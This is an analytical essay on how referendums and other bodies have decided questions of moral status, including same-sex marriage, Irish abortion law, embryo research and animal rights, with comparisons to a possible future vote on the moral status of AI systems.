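Florida and New Jersey illustrate how the possibility of an initiative could affect policy without a vote. In 1999 Ward Connerly, who had led the successful campaign against affirmative action in California, announced a petition drive for a similar measure in Florida. Polls showed Florida voters backing it by more than two to one. Governor Jeb Bush, who had previously opposed Connerly's efforts, issued an executive order that ended racial preferences in state hiring, contracting and university admissions, along with a plan to keep universities diverse.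 In New Jersey, which has no initiative, the sponsor of a similar ban estimated that 60% to 70% of the public supported it, but the bills never got out of committee.

Lewis treats New Jersey as an example of the legislative filter working. A supporter of the ban would say the legislature ignored the public, and Lewis accepts that affirmative action bans could be described as treating everybody alike. Both sides can agree that initiatives bring law closer to majority opinion. If so, an initiative on AI moral status would mostly give more weight to whatever the public thought about AI systems at the time.

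John Matsusaka, an economist at the University of Southern California who defends initiatives, wrote in 2004 that on minority rights "the most defensible position is one of agnosticism". He has also replied to critics that legislatures passed the Jim Crow laws, which segregated the American South, and that elected officials interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. He argues that no initiative of the past fifty years has been nearly as harmful as either.

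Matsusaka's examples refute the idea that elected government is safe for minorities by default, but they don't show that voters would have behaved better. Southern states had kept most Black citizens from voting, and Oklahoma's voters used an initiative for that purpose. Polls in 1942 found that most Americans favoured moving Japanese immigrants away from the Pacific coast. The Supreme Court also failed to protect minorities when it accepted segregation in 1896 and the wartime exclusion orders in 1944.

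Jim Crow also shows that Madison's argument depends on minorities having votes to offer legislators in a bargain. Disenfranchised Black southerners had almost none, and AI systems would have none. Leaving decisions to a legislature instead of a popular vote would therefore probably help AI systems less than it helps gay or Latino Americans, unless human voters took up their cause.

### Do campaigns create hostility?

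A vote might harm a minority even if the minority wins it. Donovan argues that campaigns over ballot measures differ from candidate campaigns, in which party loyalty and the incumbent's record dominate. In a vote on minority rights, voters decide one issue about one group, so the measure's backers have a reason to present the group as a threat. The official summary of Oregon's Measure 9 classed homosexuality with paedophilia. Later campaigns against same-sex marriage dropped that language but still ran advertisements warning about what schools would teach children.

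Donovan and Tolbert tested this idea with the 2004 elections, when thirteen states voted on banning same-sex marriage and all approved a ban. The American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, had asked people in 2002 to rate various groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, and it interviewed the same people again just after the 2004 election. Donovan and Tolbert could therefore check whether people in states with a marriage vote were more likely to rate gays and lesbians at 10 or lower in 2004, after accounting for their 2002 ratings.

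Donovan and Tolbert found that marriage measures did not increase animosity in the average person but had a large effect among religious people. Donovan (2013), in *Campaigns for ballot initiatives on minority rights may increase animosity towards these groups*, puts the probability of increased animosity at 0.11 for a religious respondent in a state without a marriage measure and 0.29 for a similar respondent in a state with one. Donovan and Tolbert had expected this effect among religious people because campaigners used church directories and sermons to reach voters.

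Because the survey asked the same people twice, its results can't be explained by the voting states having more hostile residents to begin with. But campaigners and legislators chose where to hold the votes, so opinion among religious people in those states may already have been moving in a different direction from opinion elsewhere. A very low rating is also only a proxy for feeling threatened, and the survey didn't follow people for long enough to show whether the hostility lasted. Nationally, support for same-sex marriage still rose from 27% in 1996 to 50% in 2012, according to Gallup polls that Donovan cites.

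Donovan's remedy is to limit what initiatives can cover, as some states already do. Massachusetts, for instance, doesn't allow initiatives on religion or the courts. A court can strike a measure down after the vote, but by then the campaign has taken place.

### Amendment 2 and the Supreme Court

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution promises every person "the equal protection of the laws", and judges have used it to overturn several popular votes, including California's repeal of its housing law.

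The leading case on gay rights is *Romer v. Evans* (1996). Denver, Boulder and Aspen had banned discrimination based on sexual orientation in jobs, housing and other areas. In 1992 about 53% of Colorado's voters approved Amendment 2, an initiative that cancelled those protections and prohibited the state and its cities from adopting new ones. A state judge blocked the amendment before it took effect, and the Supreme Court struck it down 6–3.

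The majority objected that Amendment 2 changed the political rules for gay people alone, but it did not hold that Colorado had to protect them from discrimination. Other groups that wanted protection could lobby a city council, while gay Coloradans would first have had to amend the state constitution. The majority found this burden so much broader than the reasons offered for it that they could explain it only by hostility to the group. Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that voters were entitled to express a moral view, and that the court was taking sides in a cultural dispute that voters should settle.

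Soon afterwards *Can We Relax Now?*, an essay on ballot measures after *Romer*, warned gay Americans against reading too much into the victory, because a measure that repealed an existing protection without forbidding new ones might well survive in court. The Supreme Court later upheld Michigan's 2006 initiative against affirmative action in *Schuette v. Coalition to Defend Affirmative Action* (2014), even though, like the measure struck down in *Romer*, it required opponents to amend the state constitution.

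### Proposition 8

In 2000, about 61% of California voters approved an initiative that limited marriage to a man and a woman. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed two bills that would have legalized same-sex marriage, saying the courts or the voters should decide the issue. The 2000 law stood until May 2008, when the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that it violated the state constitution. About 18,000 same-sex couples married over the next five months.

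Opponents of the ruling had already gathered signatures for Proposition 8, an initiative to override it by putting the same definition of marriage into the state constitution. The measure passed in November 2008 with 52% of the vote, and same-sex weddings stopped. In 2009 the state's highest court upheld the amendment but left the 18,000 existing same-sex marriages valid.

Two couples then sued in federal court. After a trial with witnesses on both sides, Judge Vaughn Walker ruled in August 2010 that Proposition 8 violated the Fourteenth Amendment. An appeals court agreed in 2012 on narrower grounds. Relying on *Romer*, it held that the voters had taken an existing right away from one group without a legitimate reason. The ban stayed in force during the appeals.

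By then the state's governor and attorney general had refused to defend Proposition 8, and its sponsors had taken over the defense. In June 2013, in *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the sponsors had no legal standing to appeal. This left Walker's ruling in place, and weddings resumed more than four and a half years after the vote. The Court did not decide whether voters could ban same-sex marriage until two years later, when *Obergefell v. Hodges* struck down the remaining state bans.

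The 2013 ruling bothered some people who had no objection to same-sex marriage. Initiatives exist to let citizens make law when officials won't, but the ruling meant officials could defeat one by declining to defend it in court. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote both *Romer* and *Obergefell*, dissented for this reason.

Courts are also not fully insulated from voters. Lewis points out that judges who face elections may hesitate to overturn a decision made by the voters who can remove them. In 2009 Iowa's supreme court unanimously allowed same-sex marriage, and in 2010 voters removed all three justices on the ballot.

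### Votes to repeal the bans

Proposition 8's wording stayed in California's constitution after 2013, although nobody could enforce it. In 2024 about 63% of voters approved Proposition 3, which the legislature had put on the ballot to replace that wording with a statement that the right to marry is fundamental. The measure changed nobody's marriage at the time, but it would matter if the Supreme Court overturned *Obergefell*.

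California's electorate reversed itself in sixteen years, and others did the same. Voters in Washington, Maine and Maryland approved same-sex marriage in 2012. Nevada's voters removed a marriage ban from their constitution in 2020, and Colorado's and Hawaii's removed similar provisions in 2024. Opinion changed partly because gay people could vote and could argue their own case, often to relatives and colleagues. Some older opponents also died and younger supporters replaced them.

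The reversals are good evidence that an electorate can correct its own mistake, but they came after most of the damage was over. Colorado's voters, for example, approved their ban on same-sex marriage in 2006 and repealed it ten years after a court had made it unenforceable. Marriage is also only one issue, and public opinion about it changed unusually fast.

In the 2026 midterm cycle, voters considered 146 statewide measures, on subjects including LGBTQ rights (Treisman, 2026, *Where voters stand on state ballot measures*). Missouri's legislature wrote one that combined a ban on gender-transition treatment for minors with new restrictions on abortion, so the vote total could not show what Missourians thought about either issue alone.

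## The status of the unborn: Irish referendums and a British expert committee

Votes on the unborn are probably the closest precedent for a vote on AI moral status, because an embryo or foetus cannot argue its own case and biology cannot settle how much it matters morally. Gay Americans, by contrast, helped to change public opinion by arguing their case to relatives and colleagues. People who agree on when an embryo's heart starts beating still disagree about whether it has the same claim to life as a child. One important difference is that nobody can yet say whether an AI system feels anything, so much of the dispute about AI is over facts.

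Irish voters gave opposite answers in 1983 and 2018. Most eligible Italians did not vote in their 2005 referendum, so it failed. In Britain, the government referred the question of embryos to an appointed committee, and Parliament then decided.

### Ireland's Eighth Amendment

Abortion was already a serious crime in Ireland under an act of 1861, but campaigners wanted a constitutional ban because they feared that judges might legalise it. In 1973 the Irish Supreme Court found a right to marital privacy that prevented parliament from outlawing contraceptives, and in the same year the US Supreme Court relied on privacy to legalise abortion in *Roe v. Wade*. Cunningham, O'Malley and Quinlan (2025), in *Campaigns, Mobilisation, and Composition Effects in the 2018 Irish Abortion Referendum*, think it was reasonable to worry that Irish judges might do the same. The campaigners won over the leaders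 of both main parties, and the government called a referendum.

In September 1983, about 67% of Irish voters approved the Eighth Amendment. Its text, reproduced in referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution Bill, 1982*, acknowledged "the right to life of the unborn", with due regard to "the equal right to life of the mother".

The amendment gave the pregnant woman and the unborn an equal right to life but no rule for cases where those rights conflicted, so judges had to supply one. In the X case of 1992, a 14-year-old girl was pregnant after a rape and at risk of suicide. The Supreme Court held that the constitution allowed an abortion when the woman's life was in danger, including from suicide. Campaigners had wanted the amendment to stop judges from deciding abortion law, but the court relied on it to permit abortion in these cases.

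Governments twice asked voters to exclude suicide as a ground for abortion. In 1992 about 65% refused, while 62% approved a right to travel abroad for an abortion and 60% approved a right to obtain information about one. Voters narrowly refused again in 2002. Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *The Death of Conservative Ireland?*, note that liberals and the strictest opponents of abortion both voted "no" that time, so the result did not show what the majority wanted.

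For two decades after the X case, parliament passed no law to put the judgment into practice. Elkink and colleagues blame this partly on the bitterness of the earlier votes, which made politicians avoid the subject. In 2012 Savita Halappanavar died in hospital while pregnant, in circumstances suggesting that the amendment had influenced whether doctors could end the pregnancy to save her. Her death and a ruling from the European Court of Human Rights pushed the government into passing a law in 2013, which split Fine Gael, the main governing party, even though it was very restrictive.

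politicalreform.ie's *Analysis of the abortion (8th amendment) referendum, May 2018* (2018) argues that the amendment eventually defeated its supporters' purpose. Parliament could not make small concessions, such as allowing abortion for fatal abnormalities, so pressure for a much larger change built up. Without the amendment, on this account, Ireland would have had no referendum in 2018 and probably a more restrictive law. Nobody can check that, but the amendment did clearly prevent gradual reform.

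### The Citizens' Assembly

After the 2016 election Fine Gael formed a minority government and, as it had promised, sent the question to a citizens' assembly. Mary Laffoy, the judge who chaired it, described its work to Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2017). A polling company recruited 99 members to match the adult population by age, sex, social class and region, but set no quotas for opinions on abortion. Even a random sample of 99 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the Assembly could only be a rough guide to national opinion.

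The members met over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. They heard 25 experts on subjects including the existing law, fatal foetal abnormalities, rape and the experience of Irish women who travelled to Britain. They also listened to recordings of six women whose pregnancies the amendment had affected, and questioned 17 advocacy and other groups. The public sent more than 13,000 submissions, and members discussed a random sample.

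Laffoy chose most speakers for their expertise and impartiality. She made an exception for ethics, where members heard an overview of ethical reasoning and then pro-life and pro-choice arguments about the moral status of the foetus. Her choice of witnesses was open to challenge. *Citizens' Assembly recommends unrestricted abortion in Ireland*, by the British anti-abortion group SPUC, highlighted witnesses from BPAS, a British abortion provider, and the Guttmacher Institute, an American research organisation that supports abortion rights.

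The members never voted on whether a foetus has the moral status of a person. They first voted on the constitution, and 87% wanted to change the existing article. Then 56% wanted to replace or amend it instead of deleting it, and 57% wanted the new text to let parliament make laws on abortion and any rights of the unborn. According to I-CONnect's *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*, the result confused some people, because campaigners had been asking for plain repeal. Members then voted on when abortion should be legal.

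| Ground for a legal abortion | Members in favour |
|---|---|
| Real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life | 99% |
| Real and substantial risk to her life from suicide | 95% |
| Serious risk to her physical health | 93% |
| Serious risk to her health | 91% |
| Serious risk to her mental health | 90% |
| Pregnancy after rape | 89% |
| Abnormality likely to cause death before or soon after birth | 89% |
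| Significant abnormality not likely to cause death | 80% |
| Risk to her physical health | 79% |
| Risk to her mental health | 78% |
| Risk to her health | 78% |
| Socio-economic reasons | 72% |
| No restriction as to reasons | 64% |

Members also recommended allowing abortion for any reason up to 12 weeks, for some reasons up to 22 weeks, and for a few reasons at any stage. Voting on time limits let members who thought a foetus mattered more as it grew express that view, which a single "yes" or "no" on the amendment would not have allowed.

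### From the Assembly to the 2018 vote

A committee of members from both houses of parliament spent three months on the Assembly's report. According to *Committee recommends repealing the Eighth* (2017), it voted 14 to 6 for repeal and 12 to 5 for legal abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks. An opponent of the committee's conclusions complained on RTÉ, the state broadcaster, that the Attorney General's office had not sent anyone to defend the existing clause, despite several requests.

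The committee favoured deleting the article. But the government chose to replace it, as the Assembly had recommended (Electoral Reform Society's *The Irish abortion referendum*). The new text read "Provision may be made by law for the regulation of termination of pregnancy", so voters were deciding whether parliament should have the power to legislate. The government also told them in advance that it intended to use that power to allow abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks. According to Politicalreform.ie, announcing this beforehand was risky but proved correct, because otherwise people would have argued afterwards about what a "yes" meant, as they did in Britain after the 2016 Brexit vote.

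In May 2018 about 66% of voters supported the change. The figures below are based on the 1983 totals and those in referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018*.

| | 1983: add the amendment | 2018: remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in favour | 841,233 | 1,429,981 |
| Votes against | 416,136 | 723,632 |
| Share in favour | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| Turnout | 53.7% | 64.1% |
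| "Yes" votes as a share of the whole electorate | 35.7% | 42.5% |

Voters were still less liberal than the result suggests. In RTÉ's exit poll, over 70% agreed with allowing abortion after rape or for a fatal abnormality, but only 52% agreed with allowing it on request up to 12 weeks. Many people who had doubts about the 12-week rule seem to have voted for repeal because the alternative was to keep the ban. The Assembly, which could vote on each ground separately, backed abortion without restriction as to reasons, with 64% in favour. It had only 99 members, so the gap between its 64% and the poll's 52% could be partly chance.

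### Why the answer reversed

If there is a right answer about whether the unborn have an equal right to life, either the 1983 majority or the 2018 majority was probably wrong. (The 2018 text left the matter to parliament, so a voter could in principle have supported both amendments.) Two-thirds majorities are therefore weak evidence about moral questions.

But the reversal happened because public opinion had changed, and the referendums measured that opinion well. Polls showed a steady lead for repeal, and the average position on abortion barely moved between 2016 and 2018. Constituencies' support for repeal also closely matched their support for same-sex marriage in 2015, with a correlation of 0.95, and for divorce in 1995, with a correlation of 0.91.

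Some of that change came from new voters replacing old ones. Elkink and colleagues found that 87% of voters under 25 supported repeal, but only 30% of those over 75. The older group were all at least 40 in 1983, when 33% of all voters opposed the amendment, so that generation may have changed its mind very little. The anti-abortion vote fell by only about 118,000 in 35 years, while the other side's more than tripled.

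Generational replacement cannot explain the whole change. In surveys that Cunningham and colleagues cite, support for a total or near-total ban fell from 33.5% in 2002 to 15% in 2011, which is too fast for deaths and new voters alone. Women changed more than men. In 1983, 25% of women voted against the amendment, compared with 38% of men, but in 2018 about 72% of women and 66% of men voted to remove it.

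Some of this looks like voters learning from events. The voters of 1983 could not have known about the X case or Savita Halappanavar's death, and by 2018 voters had seen how an equal right to life affected hospital care. Most people backed abortion in the kinds of cases the amendment had made notorious. Campaigners for repeal concentrated on those cases because their private polling suggested that talk of choice and rights would put off undecided voters.

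But voters had no new evidence about the moral standing of a foetus, so any change on that point was a change in values. Weekly attendance at mass also fell, from 90% in 1973 to 30% among voters in the 2018 exit poll, and attendance predicted votes better than anything else, with age close behind. A secular liberal will probably call this progress and a devout Catholic will call it a loss, and the vote itself gives neither any reason to change their mind. One member of parliament changed his view of what the law should do without changing his view of the foetus. He said his beliefs were the same, but "I just don't believe I have the right to enforce them onto others".

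### What the Assembly did to voters

The exit poll asked voters three factual questions about the Assembly, such as whether it included only people who favoured repeal. Elkink and colleagues found that, among people of the same age, religion, party and attitude to abortion, each correct answer went with higher odds of voting "yes", equivalent to the difference between a 50% chance and about 59%. Trusting the Assembly made no difference to how people voted.

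The paper treats this as evidence that deliberation made voters more willing to depart from the status quo, but I doubt the poll can show that.

People who follow politics closely would know more about the Assembly anyway. The analysis could not separate knowledge of the Assembly from general political knowledge, because the interviewers asked about them in different parts of the sample. The result also rests on only 771 voters, and it shrinks by about half if skipped questions count as wrong answers.

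The evidence on knowledge has a similar weakness. Suiter (2018), in *Lessons from Ireland's recent referendums*, reports that close to 90% of voters felt they fully understood the issues in the marriage and abortion referendums, both of which followed assemblies. In an earlier referendum on children's rights the figure was 47%, but that covered only "no" voters. Most Irish adults had also been arguing about abortion for decades, and voters who feel informed may not be.

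Cunningham and colleagues think the campaign mainly changed who voted. They estimate that turnout among women rose from 66% at the 2016 election to almost 80%, while turnout among men fell from 78% to about 65%. These levels must be too high, because together they imply a national turnout above 70%, and the official figure was 64%. The direction of the change is more believable, because turnout was also higher in constituencies with more women, which is unusual.

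The Assembly probably influenced politicians more than voters. Its recommendations showed them that they could support a liberal law without ending their careers, and some avowedly pro-life members of parliament came to support the committee's similar conclusions. Many observers doubted that 99 people who wanted such a liberal law could be typical of Ireland, until the referendum suggested that they were. Few people on the losing side disputed the legitimacy of the result. However, an assembly does not guarantee such acceptance. The ECPR, a European association of political scientists, notes that later Irish referendums ostensibly followed the same process and says the method does not ensure informed voting.

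### Italy's boycott

Italy's parliament passed a law on assisted reproduction in 2004 that gave embryos strong protection. The law banned research on embryos, freezing them, and using donated sperm or eggs, according to *20 Years Since the Enactment of Italian Law No. 40/2004* (Montanari Vergallo, Marinelli and colleagues, 2025). Doctors could create no more than three embryos per cycle and had to implant them all at once. Opponents proposed five referendum questions. The Constitutional Court blocked the one that would have repealed the whole law and allowed the other four, on which Italians voted in June 2005.

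Only 25.9% of the electorate voted, far below the required majority, so the law stood. Between 75% and 88% of those who voted supported the changes, depending on the question (openDemocracy's *Who rules Italy?*, 2005). Cardinal Camillo Ruini, head of the Italian bishops' conference, had urged Catholics to boycott the vote, and billboards with a picture of a mother and child read "Life cannot be put to a vote: don't vote".

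The slogan expresses a serious argument, that a majority has no authority to decide whether some human beings count. Supporters of judicial review make the same argument for other minorities. But a boycott leaves the question in politics, because it keeps the existing law, which in this case a majority in parliament had passed. In Ireland, opponents of abortion had also been happy to put the right to life to a vote when they expected to win.

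A boycott was also good tactics. Suppose 30% of the electorate supports a change, 25% opposes it and the rest don't care. If everybody with an opinion votes, turnout is 55% and the change passes. If the opponents stay at home, turnout is 30% and the change fails for lack of turnout. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019), in *What are the best quorum rules?*, tested this in a laboratory with groups of nine people and found that a minimum turnout discouraged supporters of the status quo from voting. *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout* (2008) found the same pattern in referendums in European Union countries from 1970 to 2007, where turnout quorums raised abstention by more than ten percentage points.

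If the losing side had stayed at home in the Irish referendums, turnout would have been only 36% in 1983 and 43% in 2018. Under Italy's turnout rule, a boycott could therefore have stopped Ireland from adding the amendment in 1983 and from removing it in 2018.

Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues prefer an approval quorum, which requires a minimum share of the whole electorate to vote "yes". Opponents gain nothing by staying away under this rule, and the boycott effect basically disappeared in the experiment. With a 40% threshold, the Irish amendment would have failed in 1983 and its repeal would have passed in 2018. The Italian proposals would still have failed, since "yes" voters made up only 19% to 23% of the electorate, although the campaign would have been different under a different rule.

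The Christian Science Monitor's *In Europe, Italy now a guardian of embryo rights* mentions a complicated law, voters tired of elections, and the appeal of the beach as reasons for the low turnout besides the boycott. No Italian referendum in the previous decade had reached the quorum either, according to DW. The most serious flaw in the method is that a failed quorum leaves the law in place even though nobody can tell how many of the absent voters, 74% in this case, opposed changing it.

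Judges then made many of the changes the referendum would have made. Couples challenged the law, and the Constitutional Court struck down the three-embryo limit in 2009, the ban on donated sperm and eggs in 2014, and the ban on screening out embryos with serious genetic diseases in 2015. The court accepted that embryos deserve protection but held that parliament could not protect them while disregarding the woman's health and other interests. It left research on embryos to parliament, and the ban on that research remains. Montanari Vergallo and colleagues criticize this route, which was slow, expensive for the couples and uncertain for everyone else.

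### The Warnock committee and the 14-day rule

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978. Doctors could now create human embryos outside the body, but British law barely covered them. In July 1982 the government set up an inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend policies and safeguards, and it published the report two years later (Hansard (1984), the record of Parliament's proceedings). The inquiry's members included doctors, scientists, lawyers, a social worker and a theologian. According to The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human*, they disagreed most about research on embryos.

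The committee asked how people should treat an embryo, rather than when a person begins to exist. It concluded that an embryo deserves some legal protection, but not the same protection as a child or an adult. Research could go ahead under licence, but nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

The committee had biological reasons for choosing 14 days. BioNews' *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* explains that at about this time the embryo's three basic layers of cells form and a faint line called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will develop. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to call it a single individual. It also has no nervous system, so it cannot feel pain.

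Embryos develop continuously, and none of this proves that their moral status changes on day 14. A limit of 12 or 17 days would have been about as easy to defend. But the law needed a definite limit, and scientists and inspectors can count days without agreeing on moral status. People who thought an embryo was just a cluster of cells could accept the rule because it allowed useful research, while those who thought embryos mattered more as they developed could accept it because it stopped research early.

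The committee's rule was a compromise among people with moderate views. Those who believed that an embryo has a full right to life from fertilisation could not accept it and were overruled. Three of the 16 members dissented and opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos specifically for research.

In 1985 the House of Commons gave initial approval, by 238 votes to 66, to a private member's bill that would have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists and patients then spent five years making the case for the research. In a free vote in 1990, members of parliament chose by 364 votes to 193 to allow research up to 14 days rather than ban it. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of that year wrote the limit into law and created an authority to license clinics and laboratories. The Commons would have banned the research in 1985 if the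 bill had been given more time, and a popular vote that year might well have done the same.

The settlement lasted, and in 2005 a Commons committee called the Warnock committee's gradual approach "the most ethically sound and pragmatic solution" (Times Higher Education's *UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Report on Human Reproductive Technologies* (2005)). But for most of that time the limit did not restrict researchers in practice, because nobody could keep an embryo alive long enough to reach it. When scientists kept embryos alive for 13 days in 2016, some of them began asking for a longer limit.

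### What made compromise possible

The Irish Assembly, made up of ordinary citizens, reached a graded answer, as the experts on the Warnock committee had. The form of the question therefore seems to have mattered more than who answered it. The committee and the Assembly could both choose among time limits and conditions, whereas Irish voters in 1983 could only accept or reject an equal right to life for the unborn.

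Campaigns also make it hard to concede points. In 2018 some leaders of the "no" side wanted to accept abortion in the hardest cases, but could not do so without splitting their coalition. By contrast, dissenters on the Warnock committee could publish their objections and leave the rest of the report intact.

The British question was easier in one respect, because a limit on embryo research prohibits some experiments, whereas a ban on abortion requires a woman to continue a pregnancy. The committee might have found it much harder to agree on abortion, so its success does not show that an expert body would have settled the Irish dispute.

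In 2018 voters did well at the narrower task of deciding whether to remove an absolute rule from the constitution after others had worked out what would replace it. Their decision also gave the new law an authority that an appointed committee could not have supplied. The Warnock committee depended on Parliament for that authority. Parliament could later amend the committee's limit by an ordinary vote, whereas the Irish had to hold another referendum to correct their clause.

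A rule like the 14-day limit might be attractive for AI systems, because it would restrict how people treat them without declaring their moral status. But it would be hard to find a measure that works as well as an embryo's age. Human embryos go through the same stages in the same order at about the same speed, so age is a good guide to their development. AI systems have no such timetable, and a developer could design a system to fall just within any limit.

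## Votes on the standing of animals and nature

Votes on animals and nature are closer to a vote on AI systems than votes on embryos are, because the electorate decides about something that isn't human. Voters have approved some limits on cruelty and some grants of rights, and rejected others. Californians twice approved more space for farm animals, but Swiss voters rejected limits on factory farming. Basel's voters refused constitutional rights for monkeys and apes by about three to one, while voters in Ecuador and Ohio approved rights for nature.

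### Primate rights in Basel

In 2016 the Swiss animal rights group Sentience launched an initiative in the canton of Basel-Stadt. It would have added to the cantonal constitution a right of non-human primates to life and to bodily and mental integrity. The canton's parliament declared it invalid in 2018, on the ground that federal law did not allow a canton to give animals fundamental rights. The cantonal constitutional court disagreed. Blattner and Fasel (2021), in *The Swiss Primate Case*, quote its ruling that cantons may "expand the circle of rights holders beyond the anthropological barrier". (Both helped to draft the initiative and advised its supporters in court.)

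Six people appealed to block the initiative and lost in September 2020. According to the Bundesgericht's *Baselstädtische Initiative "Grundrechte für Primaten" ist gültig* (2020), judges should let an initiative go to a vote if they can find a reading of it that is compatible with higher law. They found one here because cantons may go beyond the federal minimum, and the initiative would have created special rights for primates without extending human rights to them. It would have directly bound only the canton and its municipalities, which apparently kept no primates. Its effect on private research firms and on Basel's zoo, which is a company, would have been limited and indirect at most.

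The initiative was therefore valid partly because it would have had so little effect. The judges criticised the campaigners for implying on the signature sheets that primates in the canton would immediately be better protected, but thought the authorities could easily correct this before the vote. The official voting booklet, Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Darüber stimmen wir am 13. Februar 2022 ab* (2022), corrected the impression and noted that local industry had stopped keeping primates years earlier.

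The remaining question was mostly one of principle. The initiative's supporters argued that primates are intelligent, self-aware and able to plan, and that animal welfare law protects them too weakly because it also regulates how people may use and kill them. The government replied that Swiss welfare law was already among the strictest in the world, and that rights for primates would blur the line between humans and animals and weaken human rights. It also worried about the signal the initiative would send to zoos and researchers. It did not deny that primates can suffer, so better evidence about their minds would probably not have changed its position.

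During the campaign, a health minister appeared in a video for the "no" committee in front of a poster reading "animal protection, not human rights". The initiative had never asked for human rights, according to an objection raised in the cantonal parliament (Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt, *Interpellation Nr. 11*, 2022).

In February 2022 voters in Basel-Stadt rejected an initiative on basic rights for primates by 38,150 votes to 12,895, according to the canton's *Kantonale Abstimmung vom 13. Februar 2022* (2022). The initiative won 25.3% of the vote on a turnout of 51%. In Sentience's *Cantonal initiative “Basic rights for primates”*, the campaigners call the result a success for a pioneering project and complain that the vote was held on the same day as a hopeless national initiative to ban all animal experiments.

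On 13 February 2022, about 27% of voters in the city of Basel, which cast most of the canton's votes, supported rights for primates, while only 20.5% supported the ban on animal experiments (Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Eidgenössische Abstimmung vom 13. Februar 2022* (2022)). So a proposal for rights did better than a proposal to stop something that hurts animals. The obvious explanation is that a ban on experiments would have damaged the drug companies Roche and Novartis, which are based in Basel, whereas rights for primates would have changed almost nothing. Nationally, the ban won 21%, and it was the fourth of its kind that Swiss voters had rejected (JURIST's *Switzerland voters reject ban on animal testing* (2022)).

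### Lawyers for animals

A right is of little use to a being that cannot go to court. In 1991, 83% of voters in the canton of Zurich addressed this by approving an animal lawyer, an official who represented animals in criminal cases about cruelty. *Die Stimme der Tiere verstummt* (Ellner 2010) reports that Zurich dealt with 172 such cases in 2009, while the canton of Valais recorded six from 2001 to 2009. Valais has far fewer people, but that can't explain so large a gap. People there were probably less likely to be prosecuted for cruelty.

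In 2010 Swiss voters rejected a national initiative that would have required every canton to appoint an animal lawyer. It lost in every canton, with 70.5% against, according to Burgos, Hirter and Schnyder (2025), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*. Opponents called the post bureaucratic and unnecessary, and the government argued that cantons already had the tools to enforce the law. Some farmers took the proposal as a sign of distrust. Supporters answered that many cases of mistreatment ended without a conviction because the authorities had no time to pursue them.

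Even in Zurich, 63.5% voted against the initiative. The next day three members of the cantonal parliament, Zanetti, Egli and Heusser, moved to abolish the canton's post of animal lawyer, arguing in *Aufhebung des Amts des Tieranwalts* (2010) that opinion had evidently shifted since 1991. That was a doubtful reading of the vote, because a Zurich voter could like the canton's own arrangement without wanting to impose it on Valais. It then emerged that parliament had already abolished the post by passing a revised law without noticing that the law removed it. The last animal lawyer, Antoine Goetschel, had warned the initiative's backers that they were putting the post at risk. A lawyer in the canton's veterinary office took over the work, as 40% of a full-time job.

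### Swiss factory farming

The group that wanted rights for primates also proposed a national ban on factory farming, which voters rejected in September 2022. It would have made the 2018 rules of Bio Suisse, an organic label, the minimum standard for all farm animals, applied comparable rules to imports, and given farms up to 25 years to adapt. The vote was 62.9% against, and Basel-Stadt was the only canton in favour, with 55% (Stahl 2023, *Massentierhaltungsinitiative scheitert*).

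Basel-Stadt offers the best evidence that voters accept limits on cruelty but refuse rights. Within eight months, 55% of its voters backed a ban on factory farming and 75% rejected rights for primates. They weren't hostile to animals, since support for animal lawyers in 2010 was higher there than in any other canton, at 44.3% (BFS's *Tierschutzanwalt-Initiative*). But Basel-Stadt is almost entirely urban, and the farmers who would have had to rebuild their barns lived in other cantons, where the ban lost.

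The national result is harder to reconcile with the idea. gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse September 2022* (2022), a survey taken after the vote, found that 64% of voters agreed that factory-like farms were unworthy of Swiss agriculture, as did 48% of those who had voted "no". But 71% of voters expected food prices to rise, and 59% thought the existing law was strict enough. Asked for their main reason in their own words, 45% of "no" voters said that current rules sufficed or that the proposal went too far in some practical way, and 17% mentioned prices or imports.

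Swiss animal protection law was already strict. Voters approved the country's first general animal protection act in 1978, with about 82% in favour, and Switzerland had banned battery cages for hens by 1992, decades before California required cage-free eggs. A vote on animal cruelty is a vote on changing the present rules, so animals in a strict country that votes "no" may still be better off than animals in a lax country that votes "yes".

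The Swiss government had proposed a milder alternative, which would have put the welfare of all animals into the constitution without the organic standards or import rules. Parliament rejected that too, so voters could choose only between the full ban and no change. Some "no" voters who disliked factory farming might have voted for the compromise.

In all three Swiss defeats, elected politicians had voted the same way as the public later did.

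| Proposal | Voters in favour | Legislators in favour (excluding abstentions) |
|---|---|---|
| Animal lawyers, 2010 | 29.5% | 28% of the lower house, 17% of the upper |
| Rights for primates, Basel-Stadt, 2022 | 25.3% | 31% of the cantonal parliament |
| Ban on factory farming, 2022 | 37.1% | 42% of the lower house, 20% of the upper |

Some voters follow their party's recommendation, which may explain part of the agreement. Still, these cases give no reason to think that parliaments would have treated animals much better or much worse than voters did.

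Polls favoured the factory farming ban until about a month before the vote. VIER PFOTEN's *Massentierhaltungsinitiative* (2022) acknowledged that support for Swiss initiatives often falls as the vote approaches. Voters start with a sympathetic idea and then hear what it would cost. An early poll in favour of protecting AI systems would probably be just as unreliable for predicting the result of a vote.

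### California's space requirements

In November 2008 California voters approved Proposition 2 with about 63% of the vote (8.2 million to 4.7 million). According to the official summary, *Standards for Confining Farm Animals* (2008), farmers had to give egg-laying hens, pregnant pigs and veal calves enough room to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs and turn around. Offenders faced a fine of up to $1,000 or up to 180 days in jail. On the same day, California voters also took away same-sex couples' right to marry, so support for animal welfare is evidently a poor guide to how voters will treat a human minority.

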